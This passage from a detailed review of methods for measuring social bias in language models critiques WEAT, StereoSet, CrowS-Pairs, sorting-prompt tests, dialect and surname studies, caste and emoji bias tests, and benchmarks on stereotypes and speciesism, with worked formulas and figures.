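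CrowS-Pairs already compares two groups, so Pikuliak and colleagues changed the trait. If a model assigns a higher probability to "Women are weak" than to "Men are weak" because of a stereotype, it should not also assign a higher probability to "Women are strong" than to "Men are strong". Across their datasets, scores for the original and changed pairs correlated at 0.52 to 0.89, so something other than the stereotype affected both. Negating the sentences ("Women aren't weak") barely changed the average score, though the margins of error were wide.

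CrowS-Pairs passed part of the check. When Pikuliak and colleagues applied the CrowS-Pairs method to StereoSet's gender items, the model preferred the sentence about the stereotyped group in 61% of the original pairs but only 44% of the changed pairs.

To correct both measures, Pikuliak and colleagues subtract StereoSet's score for the control group from its score for the original group:

f = [log p(stereotype | group) − log p(anti-stereotype | group)] − [log p(stereotype | control) − log p(anti-stereotype | control)]

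On average, f was positive in all three StereoSet categories tested, so RoBERTa associated the stereotypes more strongly with the groups they were about. But f and the original StereoSet score agreed on the direction of only 54 to 62% of individual items, and about half would agree by chance.

The new score is a double difference like WEAT, so it also removes any stereotype that the model applies equally to both groups. Pikuliak and colleagues accept that equal treatment alone does not make a model unbiased. Their example is a model that produces hate speech against men half of the time and against women the other half.

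The items themselves are a further problem. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two other collections of paired sentences, and found that they often rest on unstated assumptions and fail to make clear what they measure. According to Pikuliak and colleagues, Blodgett's team judged up to 94% of StereoSet's items problematic and only 3% of those in CrowS-Pairs admissible. When Nangia and colleagues, who created CrowS-Pairs, had earlier asked paid online workers, they found 62% of StereoSet's items and 80% of their own valid. These estimates depend heavily on the standard used, but some items fail any reasonable one. One StereoSet item is about Norway's cold climate, and several "gender" items about grandmothers or schoolboys are really about age.

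The two collections also cover different stereotypes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) sorted 410 of their gender sentences by topic. Roles and behaviours made up 53.5% of the CrowS-Pairs sentences but only 22.0% of the StereoSet ones. Giving each topic equal weight made the results of the two tests correlate more closely. So a model can score higher on one test than the other because of the mix of topics.

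### Which claims a large score supports

A large d with a small p supports the claim that, in the model tested, the particular words in X lean towards A more than those in Y do, by more than regrouping the words at random would usually produce. The claim is stronger if the result survives changes that should not matter. For example, Ono and colleagues tested male and female names with career and family words, and found a significant result in six of seven models both before and after whitening, with d at least 0.99 every time.

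A large d does not show how large the contrast is or what caused it. Finding the cause requires evidence from outside the test, such as counts from the training text or a comparison of names with similar frequencies. Without that evidence, a large d on a race test could come from hostile writing in the training text, a shortage of African American names there, or both.

Ranking models by d is even riskier. On the race test with 16 names in each set, GloVe had the highest score of the seven models (1.32) and the retrained RoBERTa was fifth. After whitening, the retrained RoBERTa had the highest score (1.07) and GPT-2 dropped from fourth place to last. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) notes that WEAT began as an indicator that a bias exists and that researchers later turned it into a predictor. Using it as a predictor requires evidence about what models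 do, which an effect size alone does not provide.

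## Association tests by prompt, and what they say about behaviour

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, the published version of their 2024 paper, test only what a model writes, partly because the embeddings of chat models are often private. Another reason was that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, looked almost unbiased on the usual benchmarks. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. Bai and colleagues suspected that such benchmarks detect only blatant bias and that the associations were still there.

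### The sorting prompt

A typical prompt has the model sort seven words about home and seven about work between "Julia" and "Ben". The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

score = (share of home words given to Julia) + (share of work words given to Ben) − 1

In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 paired five of seven humanities with "girl" and five of seven sciences with "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another answer, about pleasant and unpleasant words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1.

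Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 prompts on eight models, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models were two versions each of GPT and Claude and four based on Llama, all now outdated. The average score was above zero (t = 76.39), and scores showed a bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, all except Asian and Hispanic names. With so many prompts, even a small bias would be statistically significant, but this one was moderate, with an average 0.42 standard deviations above zero (t divided by the square root of the number of prompts). Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones.

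The prompt-based scores are related to the older embedding-based ones. Bai and colleagues computed a WEAT score from two of OpenAI's public embedding models, because they had no access to GPT-4's own embeddings. It correlated with GPT-4's sorting score at 0.36 across prompts, and at 0.72 after averaging over the prompts for each stereotype.

### A subtraction in disguise

The sorting score looks like a sum, but it has the same blind spot as WEAT. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, used the test on two writers, one of whom writes in a dialect and the other in standard German. The model assigns ten adjectives to them, five like "illiterate" and five like "scholarly". If it gives all ten to the dialect writer, the score is

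5/5 + 0/5 − 1 = 0

The model has called the dialect writer uneducated at every opportunity, but it has also called the same writer educated, and the two cancel. To see why, let p be the share of "uneducated" words that go to the dialect writer, and q the share of "educated" words that go to the same writer. The standard writer gets the remaining "educated" words, a share of 1 − q, so

score = p + (1 − q) − 1 = p − q

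Any general tendency to choose one writer raises p and q together and drops out.

Both papers print a formula that differs from the one their worked examples follow. The printed formula divides by the number of words each writer received, so the answer above would give 5/10 + 0/0, which is undefined. It equals (p − q) / ((p + q)(2 − p − q)). Like the worked examples' method, it gives zero when p and q are equal, apart from the undefined cases, but it exaggerates the score when one writer gets most of the words. If the dialect writer gets every word except one "educated" one, the worked examples' method gives 0.2 and the printed formula gives 5/9 + 1/1 − 1 = 0.56. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* uses the same test and describes the worked examples' method.

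With WEAT, a researcher can go back to the four averages and look for an association that both groups share. The sorting test doesn't allow this, because it assigns every "uneducated" word to one writer or the other. The two writers' shares of these words always average one half, whatever the model has learned, and the same is true of the "educated" words. The test therefore can't show whether the model associates "uneducated" words with both writers or with neither.

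*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in a sorting test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". The test shows which group a model picks when it must pick one, but not whether it would have applied the negative words to anyone if it had been free to leave them out.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared forced answers with answers that allowed a model to decline. The study used ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. In the forced version, eight recent models had to divide 100 points among levels of social status, once for the prestige of a person's university and once for the type of secondary school. In the other version, a model could reply that a surname was not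 enough information to answer.

GPT-5.4 Mini gave elite surnames 41 more points for high status than common ones when it had to answer, but it and three other models always declined when allowed to. Gemini 3.6 Flash, also allowed to decline, inferred a status from every elite surname but from none of the common or rare ones. These answers support a link between elite surnames and high status, but not the link between common surnames and low status that the 62-point difference in its forced answers might also suggest.

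### Two texts with the same meaning

The strongest argument for difference tests comes from research on dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, and had the models produce adjectives to describe the speaker. The adjectives were more negative for the African American English texts. But the models showed little bias when a prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, so direct questions would not have revealed the prejudice.

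Suppose the log probability of an adjective is the sum of three parts, which depend on how common the adjective is, what the text is about and which dialect it uses. The first two parts are the same for both versions of a text, so subtracting one log probability from the other cancels them and leaves the effect of the dialect. When Takeshita and colleagues subtracted the scores for one kind of sentence from those for another, they lost the link between an animal and a word, which was arguably the most interesting part. Subtraction with matched texts mainly removes word frequency and topic, which nobody studying dialect prejudice wants to measure. It still misses any contempt in the model's output that is equal for speakers of both dialects.

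Bui and colleagues extended this design to seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They took 350 Wikipedia articles written in dialect, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations. They tested ten models on six traits that surveys associate with dialect speakers. Each model sorted adjectives in two conditions. In one it saw only the texts, and in the other the prompt described a writer in words such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect".

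Of the 120 combinations of model, trait and condition, 113 showed a significant bias. When GPT-5 Mini was given only the texts, its score for the trait "uneducated" was 1.0. To check whether the models were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling, Bui and colleagues compared standard texts with copies in which random changes had corrupted about half the words. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against corrupted text. This second comparison is useful because it separates prejudice against a dialect from prejudice against apparent mistakes.

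Bui and colleagues also found that naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing it, which limits what the American study can support. In the sorting task, the two conditions differed significantly in 44 of 60 comparisons, and naming gave the higher score in 70% of these. So the advantage of indirect tests probably depends on the group. Bui and colleagues note that safety work concentrates on problems like sexism and racism and largely overlooks dialect. If this explains the result, models have been trained to avoid biased answers when a prompt mentions race but not when it mentions Bavarian, so a direct question about Bavarian is enough to reveal the bias.

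### People who take the same test

Researchers usually call the sorting score a measure of implicit bias, after the test in psychology. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* checked whether this label fits by giving people the sorting task. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with words from Sranan, Moroccan heritage languages and others. The models matched each Straattaal word and each standard Dutch equivalent with one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas.

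Forty Dutch speakers each did the same task four times, with 12 words. Their average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 tests, they gave every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every standard word to the other name. The remaining 60 tests must therefore have averaged about 0.57.

The participants had no time pressure and could see the whole list. The researchers think many participants noticed the two kinds of word and applied one rule to the whole list. Such deliberate sorting is the opposite of the automatic response that the Implicit Association Test is meant to capture with reaction times. The researchers conclude that the task is indirect, because it does not ask for an opinion, but in this design mostly measures explicit attitudes.

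A high score also doesn't require prejudice. Straattaal did emerge among migrants from Suriname, Morocco, Turkey and the Dutch Antilles, so someone with no ill feeling towards its speakers could score 1 just by knowing where the words come from.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, close to the human average, while Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Because the models chose their words with some randomness, a model that favoured the stereotypical name 51% of the time and chose independently for each word would score about 0.02 on average. Scores above 0.8 therefore require either strong preferences or a pattern that the model settles into after the first few words, much like the rule people seem to have followed, and the score can't show which of these occurred.

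The study also found that indirect and direct measures agreed more closely in models than in people. Among the human participants, scores on a real Implicit Association Test correlated at only 0.19 with direct ratings of how strongly they linked each variety with migrants. Across the models, sorting scores correlated at 0.58 with the same ratings, even when the prompt did not name the varieties. In these models, the sorting test and the direct questions may draw on much the same associations.

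A model's score can change considerably when it writes out its reasoning before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning* tested models with and without this reasoning on 15 of the stereotypes from Bai and colleagues.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

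The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that change. The same experiment with neutral words that carry a positive or negative tone, such as "restore" and "cause", showed no such reduction. This suggests the models that improved had recognized a sensitive subject. But a model that recognizes the subject can lower its score just by dividing the words evenly between the names, so the drop from 0.589 to 0.181 does not show that Claude's associations became weaker.

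A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether its answers are biased. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured bias in five models' written reasoning and in their answers to questions about social groups. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases.

### From sorting to decisions

Bai and colleagues paired each word test with a decision. For example, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running two workshops, one on home and one on management, and then assigns each of them one to lead. The score is the share of decisions that disadvantage the marginalized group, with 0.5 as the neutral value. The models were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes here too, but less strongly. By the same calculation as before, the average is 0.22 standard deviations from neutral, about half the figure for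 sorting. The models also refused to make about a fifth of the decisions, but never refused to sort words.

The researchers had GPT-4 do the sorting and decision tasks in a single prompt to test whether sorting scores predict discriminatory decisions. Each one-point increase in the sorting score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.4). For example, if the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of a discriminatory decision would be 73% at a score of 1. Sorting scores predicted decisions better than embedding scores did.

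The relationship is real, but the design makes it more likely to appear. GPT-4 did the tasks one after the other, so some of the correlation may come from the model keeping its answers consistent. The decisions also reuse the ideas from the word lists, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge this may make the task less like real use.

Each decision is also a forced choice, since Julia and Ben cannot both lead the management workshop. Bai and colleagues tested how much this matters by describing one person at a time and asking GPT-4 to answer yes or no. The table gives what they call the yes-to-no ratio, which appears to be the share of yes answers.

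| Person described | Favourable role | Unfavourable role |
|---|---|---|
| Not from a marginalized group | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| From a marginalized group | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The double difference is (0.93 − 0.59) − (0.97 − 0.85) = 0.22, which shows a bias against marginalized groups. But GPT-4 approved their members for favourable roles slightly more often than it approved other people. The whole bias comes from the unfavourable roles in the second column, for which GPT-4 approved people from the other groups much less often. A forced choice between two people could not have shown this, because giving one of them the better role gives the other the worse one.

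Whether the forced or the separate version is more realistic depends on the use. An employer with one vacancy and two finalists faces a forced choice, while a program that screens applications one at a time does not.

Bui and colleagues also found bias in decisions, in 117 of 120 combinations. When GPT-5 Mini saw only the texts, it scored 0.91 for "uneducated" on a scale from −1 to 1, which means it sent the dialect writer to the job needing less education about 95% of the time. Sorting and deciding agreed closely on this trait, but not on friendliness. Nine of the 14 significant sorting results for friendliness linked dialect writers with unfriendly words. But when the models had to make choices such as matching the writers with a "chatty" and a "distant" new colleague, they tended to treat the dialect writer as the friendly one, as people do. Predicting these decisions from the sorting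 score would often have given the wrong direction.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about the 2024 version of the paper by Bai and colleagues, Jessica Hullman argues that such findings should not surprise anyone. Further training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of prompt but guarantees nothing about the rest, so a determined researcher can nearly always find a prompt that brings out a bias. Hullman suggests considering how likely a task is to come up in practice. Few people ask a chatbot to write "Julia" or "Ben" after a list of words, but many may ask one to rank job applications.

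### Earlier tests against applications

Researchers were asking whether association scores predict behaviour before there were chat models. In 2020, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* compared WEAT scores with bias in programs built on the same embeddings. The programs either worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech, in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, the two measures correlated positively only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they correlated negatively or not at all. The paper still recommends WEAT for studying human texts, but not for measuring a model's bias.

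Later work traces part of this failure to mismatched word lists. We have little reason to expect a WEAT score for the link between women and the arts to predict errors about nurses. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists taken from the application tests themselves. With these lists, WEAT scores correlated moderately to highly with bias in pronoun resolution, but little or not at all with bias in hate speech detection.

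*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same dependence. An internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications no longer did when the researchers computed it on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). A test can therefore predict behaviour fairly well when both use the same words or sentences, and Bai and colleagues designed their test this way. Needing the same sentences limits the test's usefulness, because anyone who already has them could test the application directly.

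The evidence is worse for text generation. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared standard next-word tests with three longer tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. All concerned gender and occupation. The paper found no significant correlation between the short tests and the long ones.

The first version of the paper, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), describes the method. It tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, all old models now. One of the short tests gives the model a beginning like "accountant is" and compares the probability of male words with that of female words. In the long tasks, the researchers generated 30 or 64 texts for each of 40 occupations and counted the pronouns. They then applied the same three formulas to short and long outputs. With p_m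 and p_f as the probabilities of a male and a female result for one occupation, two of them are

skew = mean of (p_m − p_f) over all occupations

neutrality = mean of |p_m − p_f| over all occupations

Opposite biases can cancel in the skew, as in WEAT, but not in neutrality, which uses absolute values. The third formula measures how much more probable stereotypical results are than anti-stereotypical ones.

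Among the three Llama models, the middle-sized one had the least bias on all three short tests. Across the nine combinations of three formulas and three long tasks, it had the least bias in only two, whereas a model picked at random would have had the least bias in three on average. The rankings also differed between long tasks, so testing with bedtime stories instead would not have reliably predicted the ranking for language exercises either.

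### Surnames and decisions in 2026

The second half of the study by Abdullah X is the most direct recent test of the link. The eight models scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname, a common surname and no name, while the evidence about qualifications or need stayed the same. The table compares the gap between elite and common surnames in the forced status question with the gap in the decisions.

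| Model | Status, in points out of 100 | Decision, in standard deviations | Shown to be within ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 | No |
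| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 | No |

The last column shows the results of an equivalence test with a limit fixed in advance. Five models passed, which is positive evidence that any effect of the surname on their decisions was tiny. These five include the three models with the strongest status associations. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest decision effect and one of the weakest associations.

Abdullah X reports a correlation of 0.201 (p = 0.633) between the status differences and the decision differences in raw score points, but this figure adds little. The correlation is about −0.19 with the standardized decision differences in the table, so even its sign depends on the scale. With only eight models, the true correlation for raw scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decision effects are also so close to zero that there is hardly anything to predict. The results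 for Gemini and Claude are more informative, because each showed a very strong association but almost no effect on decisions.

These results may differ from those of Bai and colleagues and of Bui and colleagues because the decisions were of different kinds. In the two earlier studies, the model chose between two people with almost no relevant evidence, whereas in the surname study it scored one person at a time with four kinds of relevant evidence. An association may well influence a decision only when there is nothing better to decide by. The three studies can't confirm this, because they also differ in the groups and the models, and nobody has yet varied the evidence while keeping the rest fixed. The surname study also tested a version without explicit scoring weights, and again no difference between elite and common surnames stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.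 It omitted its planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the project had exceeded its $6.75 budget limit.

Qwen 3.7 Max also scored candidates lower when they had a visible name, an effect that the main comparison hides. Candidates with an elite surname scored 2.74 points lower than the same candidates with no name, those with a common surname 3.28 points lower, and those with a rare surname 5.81 points lower. All three reductions stayed significant after the correction. The difference between elite and common surnames was only 0.54 points and not significant, because most of the penalty applies to both groups and cancels out.

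## Testing a new category of bias

Researchers testing a model for gender bias can take word lists from decades of psychology research, compare women with men, and check the result against what psychologists have found in people. Often none of this is available for a new category, such as emoji skin tones or fish. Researchers then have to write the word lists themselves, so the test can detect only the stereotypes they thought of. They also have to choose a comparison group when there is no obvious candidate, and the people who might check the lists may not see the bias.

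A null result in a new category is also easier to accept as good news, because there are no earlier results for it to contradict. When BERT seemed free of racial bias, results from other encoders gave a reason to doubt the test.

Even for a well-studied group, a list of stereotypes can miss patterns in what a model writes. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write self-descriptions of imagined people, then counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and White Americans. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list about Black Americans when it described White people than when it described Black people. The words it used were flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic", and neither model wrote "violent" or "lazy". GPT-3.5 looks almost free of the stereotype by this count, but the lists did not capture how both models kept describing Black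 women as resilient.

### Caste and region in Hindi

Swinger and colleagues remarked that an expert in the United States may not think to test for caste discrimination. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla et al., 2025), a paper from the Indian AI company Krutrim, did test for it. The team had used language models to write 540 billion tokens of training text in ten Indian languages. To check the Hindi text for bias, they trained word embeddings on it and ran WEAT on seven styles of writing, such as blog posts and textbooks.

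Their caste test compares ten names of marginalised castes, such as Valmiki and Musahar, with ten upper-caste surnames, such as Sharma and Tripathi. For the attributes, the researchers hand-picked ten unpleasant and ten pleasant words. The effect size, d, ranged from 0.56 for how-to articles to 1.09 for texts written in the voice of an imagined person.

The unpleasant words include "untouchable", "of low caste" and "backward caste", and the pleasant ones include "upper class", "pandit" and "Kshatriya" (a high-ranking caste group). Even a neutral encyclopedia article on which names belong to which caste would therefore raise the score.

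For one comparison, between web documents and text that models generated from them, Manoj and colleagues publish a score for each of the 20 attribute words. The score is the word's closeness to the marginalised names minus its closeness to the upper-caste ones. This makes it possible to repeat the calculation without the six words that name a rank:

| | Web documents | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
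| Gap between unpleasant and pleasant words, all 20 words | 0.084 | 0.055 |
| The same gap without the six words for rank | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| d, all 20 words | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| d without the six words | about 0.9 | about 0.4 |

In the generated text, about two-thirds of the gap came from the words for rank. The other unpleasant words, such as "filthy" and "beggar", were on average no closer to the marginalised names than to the upper-caste ones. In the web documents, most of the gap remained after the words for rank were removed. The reduced figures may understate the bias, since "untouchable" is a term of abuse as well as a description. With seven words left on each side, neither figure would be statistically significant. But they suggest that the two kinds of text differ in a way that the original scores of 1.11 and 0.71 do not show.

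The region test has a similar flaw. It compares marginalised groups, such as Biharis and Assamese, with dominant ones, such as Punjabis and Tamils. "Adivasi", a name for India's indigenous peoples, is both one of the marginalised groups and one of the ten "discriminatory" words. A word's cosine with itself is 1, and each list has ten words. If the calculation includes this match, it therefore adds 0.10 to the test statistic, which was 0.13 in total for textbooks.

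Manoj and colleagues report no p-values. With ten words per set, d has to reach roughly 0.74 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and none of the seven region scores reaches that. The slightly negative score for translated text (−0.13), which Manoj and colleagues see as a sign of mitigation, could easily be due to chance.

The regional contrast could also hide a bias that Hindi text may well contain, the portrayal of everyone whose first language is not Hindi as an outsider. This association would apply both to Tamils and Telugus, who are in the dominant set, and to Assamese and Nagas, who are in the marginalised set, so the subtraction would remove it. The caste test has no attribute words for the quotas that reserve some university places and government jobs for lower castes, although these quotas are a common subject of resentment. Researchers could easily add such words, but only if they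 already knew that this resentment was something to test for.

### Skin tone in emojis

Many emojis of people and hands come in a default yellow and five skin tones. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models treat the tones alike. For each of 82 emojis of people in roles, it ran a WEAT with one tone as X, another as Y, and five "good" and five "bad" emojis as attributes.

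Each target set therefore holds a single emoji, so d can only be 2 or −2, as with "door" and "curtain" earlier. Li and colleagues average these values over the roles. Every average they publish matches a mixture of 2s and −2s, so the averages can be converted back into counts. The last column of the table comes from a second test, which groups all toned emojis by tone and uses the attribute words of the original WEATs.

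| Model | Average d, light against dark | Roles in which the light tone is closer to "good" | Average d in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.610 | 74 of 82 | −0.296 |
| Llama | 1.220 | 66 of 82 | −0.465 |
| Mistral | −1.463 | 11 of 82 | 0.203 |
| Qwen | 1.659 | 75 of 82 | 0.243 |

Qwen's 75 out of 82 shows that the bias has a consistent direction, but not that it is large. The 82 results are also not independent, because they all use the same two tone markers, and a slight difference between the markers could tip most of the roles the same way. Only Qwen favours the same tone in both tests, while the other three models favour the opposite tone in the second. The second test averages over tests on subjects as different as age and careers, so associations in opposite directions can cancel.

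Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate how negative each emoji is, and converted the estimates for the six versions of a role into shares that add up to 1. An even split would give each version 0.167. In Qwen, the dark tone had 0.296 and the light tone 0.071, which fits the first test. But the default yellow had the largest share, 0.357, even though the first test placed it closer to "good" than the dark tone in 66 of the 82 roles. Converting to shares also removes the overall level of negativity. If the estimates for all six versions were 90%, each would get a share of 0.167, the same as if they were all 1%.

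The study's most straightforward result comes from counting tokens. Li and colleagues found that Mistral's tokenizer splits the marker for the dark skin tone into five tokens and every other skin-tone marker into two, so a dark-toned emoji takes more computation. An association test based on lists of good and bad words would not have revealed this difference.

### Finding associations nobody listed

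One way round the missing lists is to let a program search for associations. Swinger and colleagues did this for embeddings with a procedure that needs only a list of first names. It sorts the names into 12 clusters by their embeddings, and sorts the 30,000 most common lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or jobs. Within each category, it assigns every word to the nearest name cluster and keeps the three words with the strongest link to each cluster. For a cluster of names Xᵢ and its three words Aᵢⱼ from category j, the score is

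σ = (mean of Xᵢ − mean of all clusters) · (mean of Aᵢⱼ − mean of category j)

To find out which links are stronger than chance, the program rotates the word embeddings at random 10,000 times while keeping the names fixed, and repeats the search each time. Rotation preserves the distances among the words but removes any alignment between words and names.

In three sets of embeddings, the program found 235, 160 and 442 significant links between clusters of names and sets of words. It was given no information about race, age or religion, yet one cluster consisted largely of Israeli names, and another, mostly Hispanic, was linked to "illegal immigrant" and "deported". Swinger and colleagues then asked online workers which cluster of names society would associate with each set of words. The workers chose from eight clusters on average, and their most common choice matched the program's 65% of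 the time.

This method can miss biases, so Swinger and colleagues go too far when they suggest that finding none is evidence that there are none. The first bracket subtracts the average of all the name clusters, which removes any association that every cluster shares. The method can also miss biases about a group whose names don't form their own cluster. An Asian American cluster, for example, appeared with surnames but not with first names.

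Cheng and colleagues looked for associations in generated text instead. They used prompts like "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" to produce 2,700 self-descriptions, covering five ethnic groups and three genders. For each word, they compared its frequency f in the descriptions of one group with its frequency f₀ in the descriptions of a default group:

difference = log [ f / (1 − f) ] − log [ f₀ / (1 − f₀) ]

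They adjusted for chance variation in rare words and kept the words that were significantly more common in the first group. For Black women, a word had to pass this test against descriptions of White people and also against descriptions of men. The words included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women.

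VADER, the program that Takeshita and colleagues used, rated none of the words that stood out for any group as negative. A test with pleasant and unpleasant words would therefore have missed these patterns or counted them as favourable. Cheng and colleagues argue that the patterns are still harmful, and cite research linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to distress and poor health.

This method needs no list of stereotypes, but someone must choose the default group in advance. Cheng and colleagues chose White people and men, and acknowledge this as a limitation. A word that is equally common in both groups gets a difference of zero. For caste or animals, the default would be as open a choice as the comparison group in WEAT.

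*StereoTales* compares each group with everyone. Its prompts fix one attribute of a story's main character, such as a religion or an income level, and leave the rest to the model. With 79 attribute values and 36 situations, there are 2,844 prompts in each of ten languages, and 23 models answered all of them. Three language models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the character. The strength of a link between a fixed attribute a and an attribute b that the model added is its lift:

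lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

If 30% of Jewish characters work in finance but 5% of all characters do, the lift is 6. The study kept links that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 links. All 23 models placed non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 placed Jewish characters in finance.

Like the double difference, the lift leaves out whatever the groups share. It also can't reach 2 for any attribute that more than half of all characters have, because P(b given a) can't exceed 1. If a model made 60% of its characters men, the search would not flag "man" for any group, even one whose members were all men. The search is limited to a fixed list of 79 values, so it can't find a link with anything else.

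All three searches end with people deciding what is harmful. In *StereoTales*, 247 people in the United Kingdom rated the links, and the 15% with a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 counted as harmful. These raters also judged links from stories in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, and they may not have known what those links mean in those cultures. Swinger and colleagues tried to address this problem by testing whether workers could tell the clusters of names apart, and only 37% passed.

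Using models as raters doesn't solve this. In *StereoTales*, the models' harm ratings correlated with people's at 0.62, but the models underrated the harm of associations involving age, religion, immigration, education and income, and overrated it for gender. Models may therefore be least reliable when judging the categories that have had the least attention.

| Method | What researchers must supply | What each link is compared with |
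|---|---|---|
| Swinger and colleagues | Names | The average of all name clusters |
| Cheng and colleagues | Groups and a default group | The default group |
| *StereoTales* | A closed list of attributes | All characters together |

### Direct measures of bias against animals

Hagendorff and colleagues directly measured the kind of link that cancels out in Takeshita and colleagues' sentence contrast, and they tested more than the adjectives and the question of what pigs are good for. They looked at where 13 animal words lie in GloVe between opposites such as "love" and "hate". Farmed animals were mostly nearer to words like "ugly", "primitive" and "hate", while dogs, cats and parrots were nearer to "cute" and "love". The researchers picked the word pairs by hand, and some of the animal words have other uses, such as "hog", which is also an insult.

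They also gave GPT-3 nine situations with two animals, such as a cat and a chicken that both have legs, and asked which should be confined, which is slaughtered and which is ugly. Nothing in the situations could settle these questions. GPT-3 named only the farmed animal in seven of the nine cases for confinement, seven for slaughter and four for ugliness. Because each question asks the model to choose between two animals, the answers don't show whether it would say the same of both, unless an answer names both.

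Their questions to Delphi, a language model built to give moral verdicts, avoid this problem because each concerned a single act. Delphi answered that killing a chicken, a cow or a pig is okay, and that killing a cat or a dog is wrong. Comparing pigs with cows would have given a difference of zero, while the separate answers show that Delphi judged killing either one okay. Its verdicts also depended on the wording. Delphi called killing a pig "ok" in a slaughterhouse but "cruel" on the street. The test used only 22 prompts, so it provides examples rather than a measurement.

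In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) built a larger set called SpeciesismBench. Its 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket, cover 44 kinds of animal. A language model wrote the statements, and three people checked them. The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They called 49% of the statements about fur wrong, compared with 38% for hunting, 30% for leather and 28% for meat.

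These percentages need no comparison group, so they would detect a model's attitude towards all farmed animals. But every statement in the set is speciesist by the researchers' definition. A model that answered "speciesist" to any sentence about an animal would score 100%, and without harmless statements in the set, nobody can tell how much this tendency contributes to the 86%. The comparisons between species are also hard to interpret. The models condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits and 27% of those about sheep, but this could partly reflect differences in what the statements describe, if more of the rabbit statements are about fur or laboratories.

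The benchmark measures how models answer when asked for a verdict, which may differ from what they write otherwise. Jotautaitė and colleagues therefore also had four models continue phrases such as "Killing a pig". The models went along with 59.4% of the phrases about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused or objected to 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. They used euphemisms in 53.8% of the answers about farmed animals and 22.2% of the others. The difference of 31.6 points alone would not show that the models used euphemisms for both groups.

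A sentence contrast would still add to these studies, because neither varied the grammar while keeping the animal and the act fixed. They therefore can't show whether calling a pig "it" changes what a model writes next.

### What evidence a new measure needs

Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that a bias score means nothing until someone states what an unbiased result would be. They define bias as the distance between a model's associations and a stated reference. For a concept T and groups G₁ to Gₖ, they measure the strength of each association, divide by the total to get shares p, and add up the absolute differences from the reference shares p₀:

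bias = |p₁ − p₀₁| + … + |pₖ − p₀ₖ|

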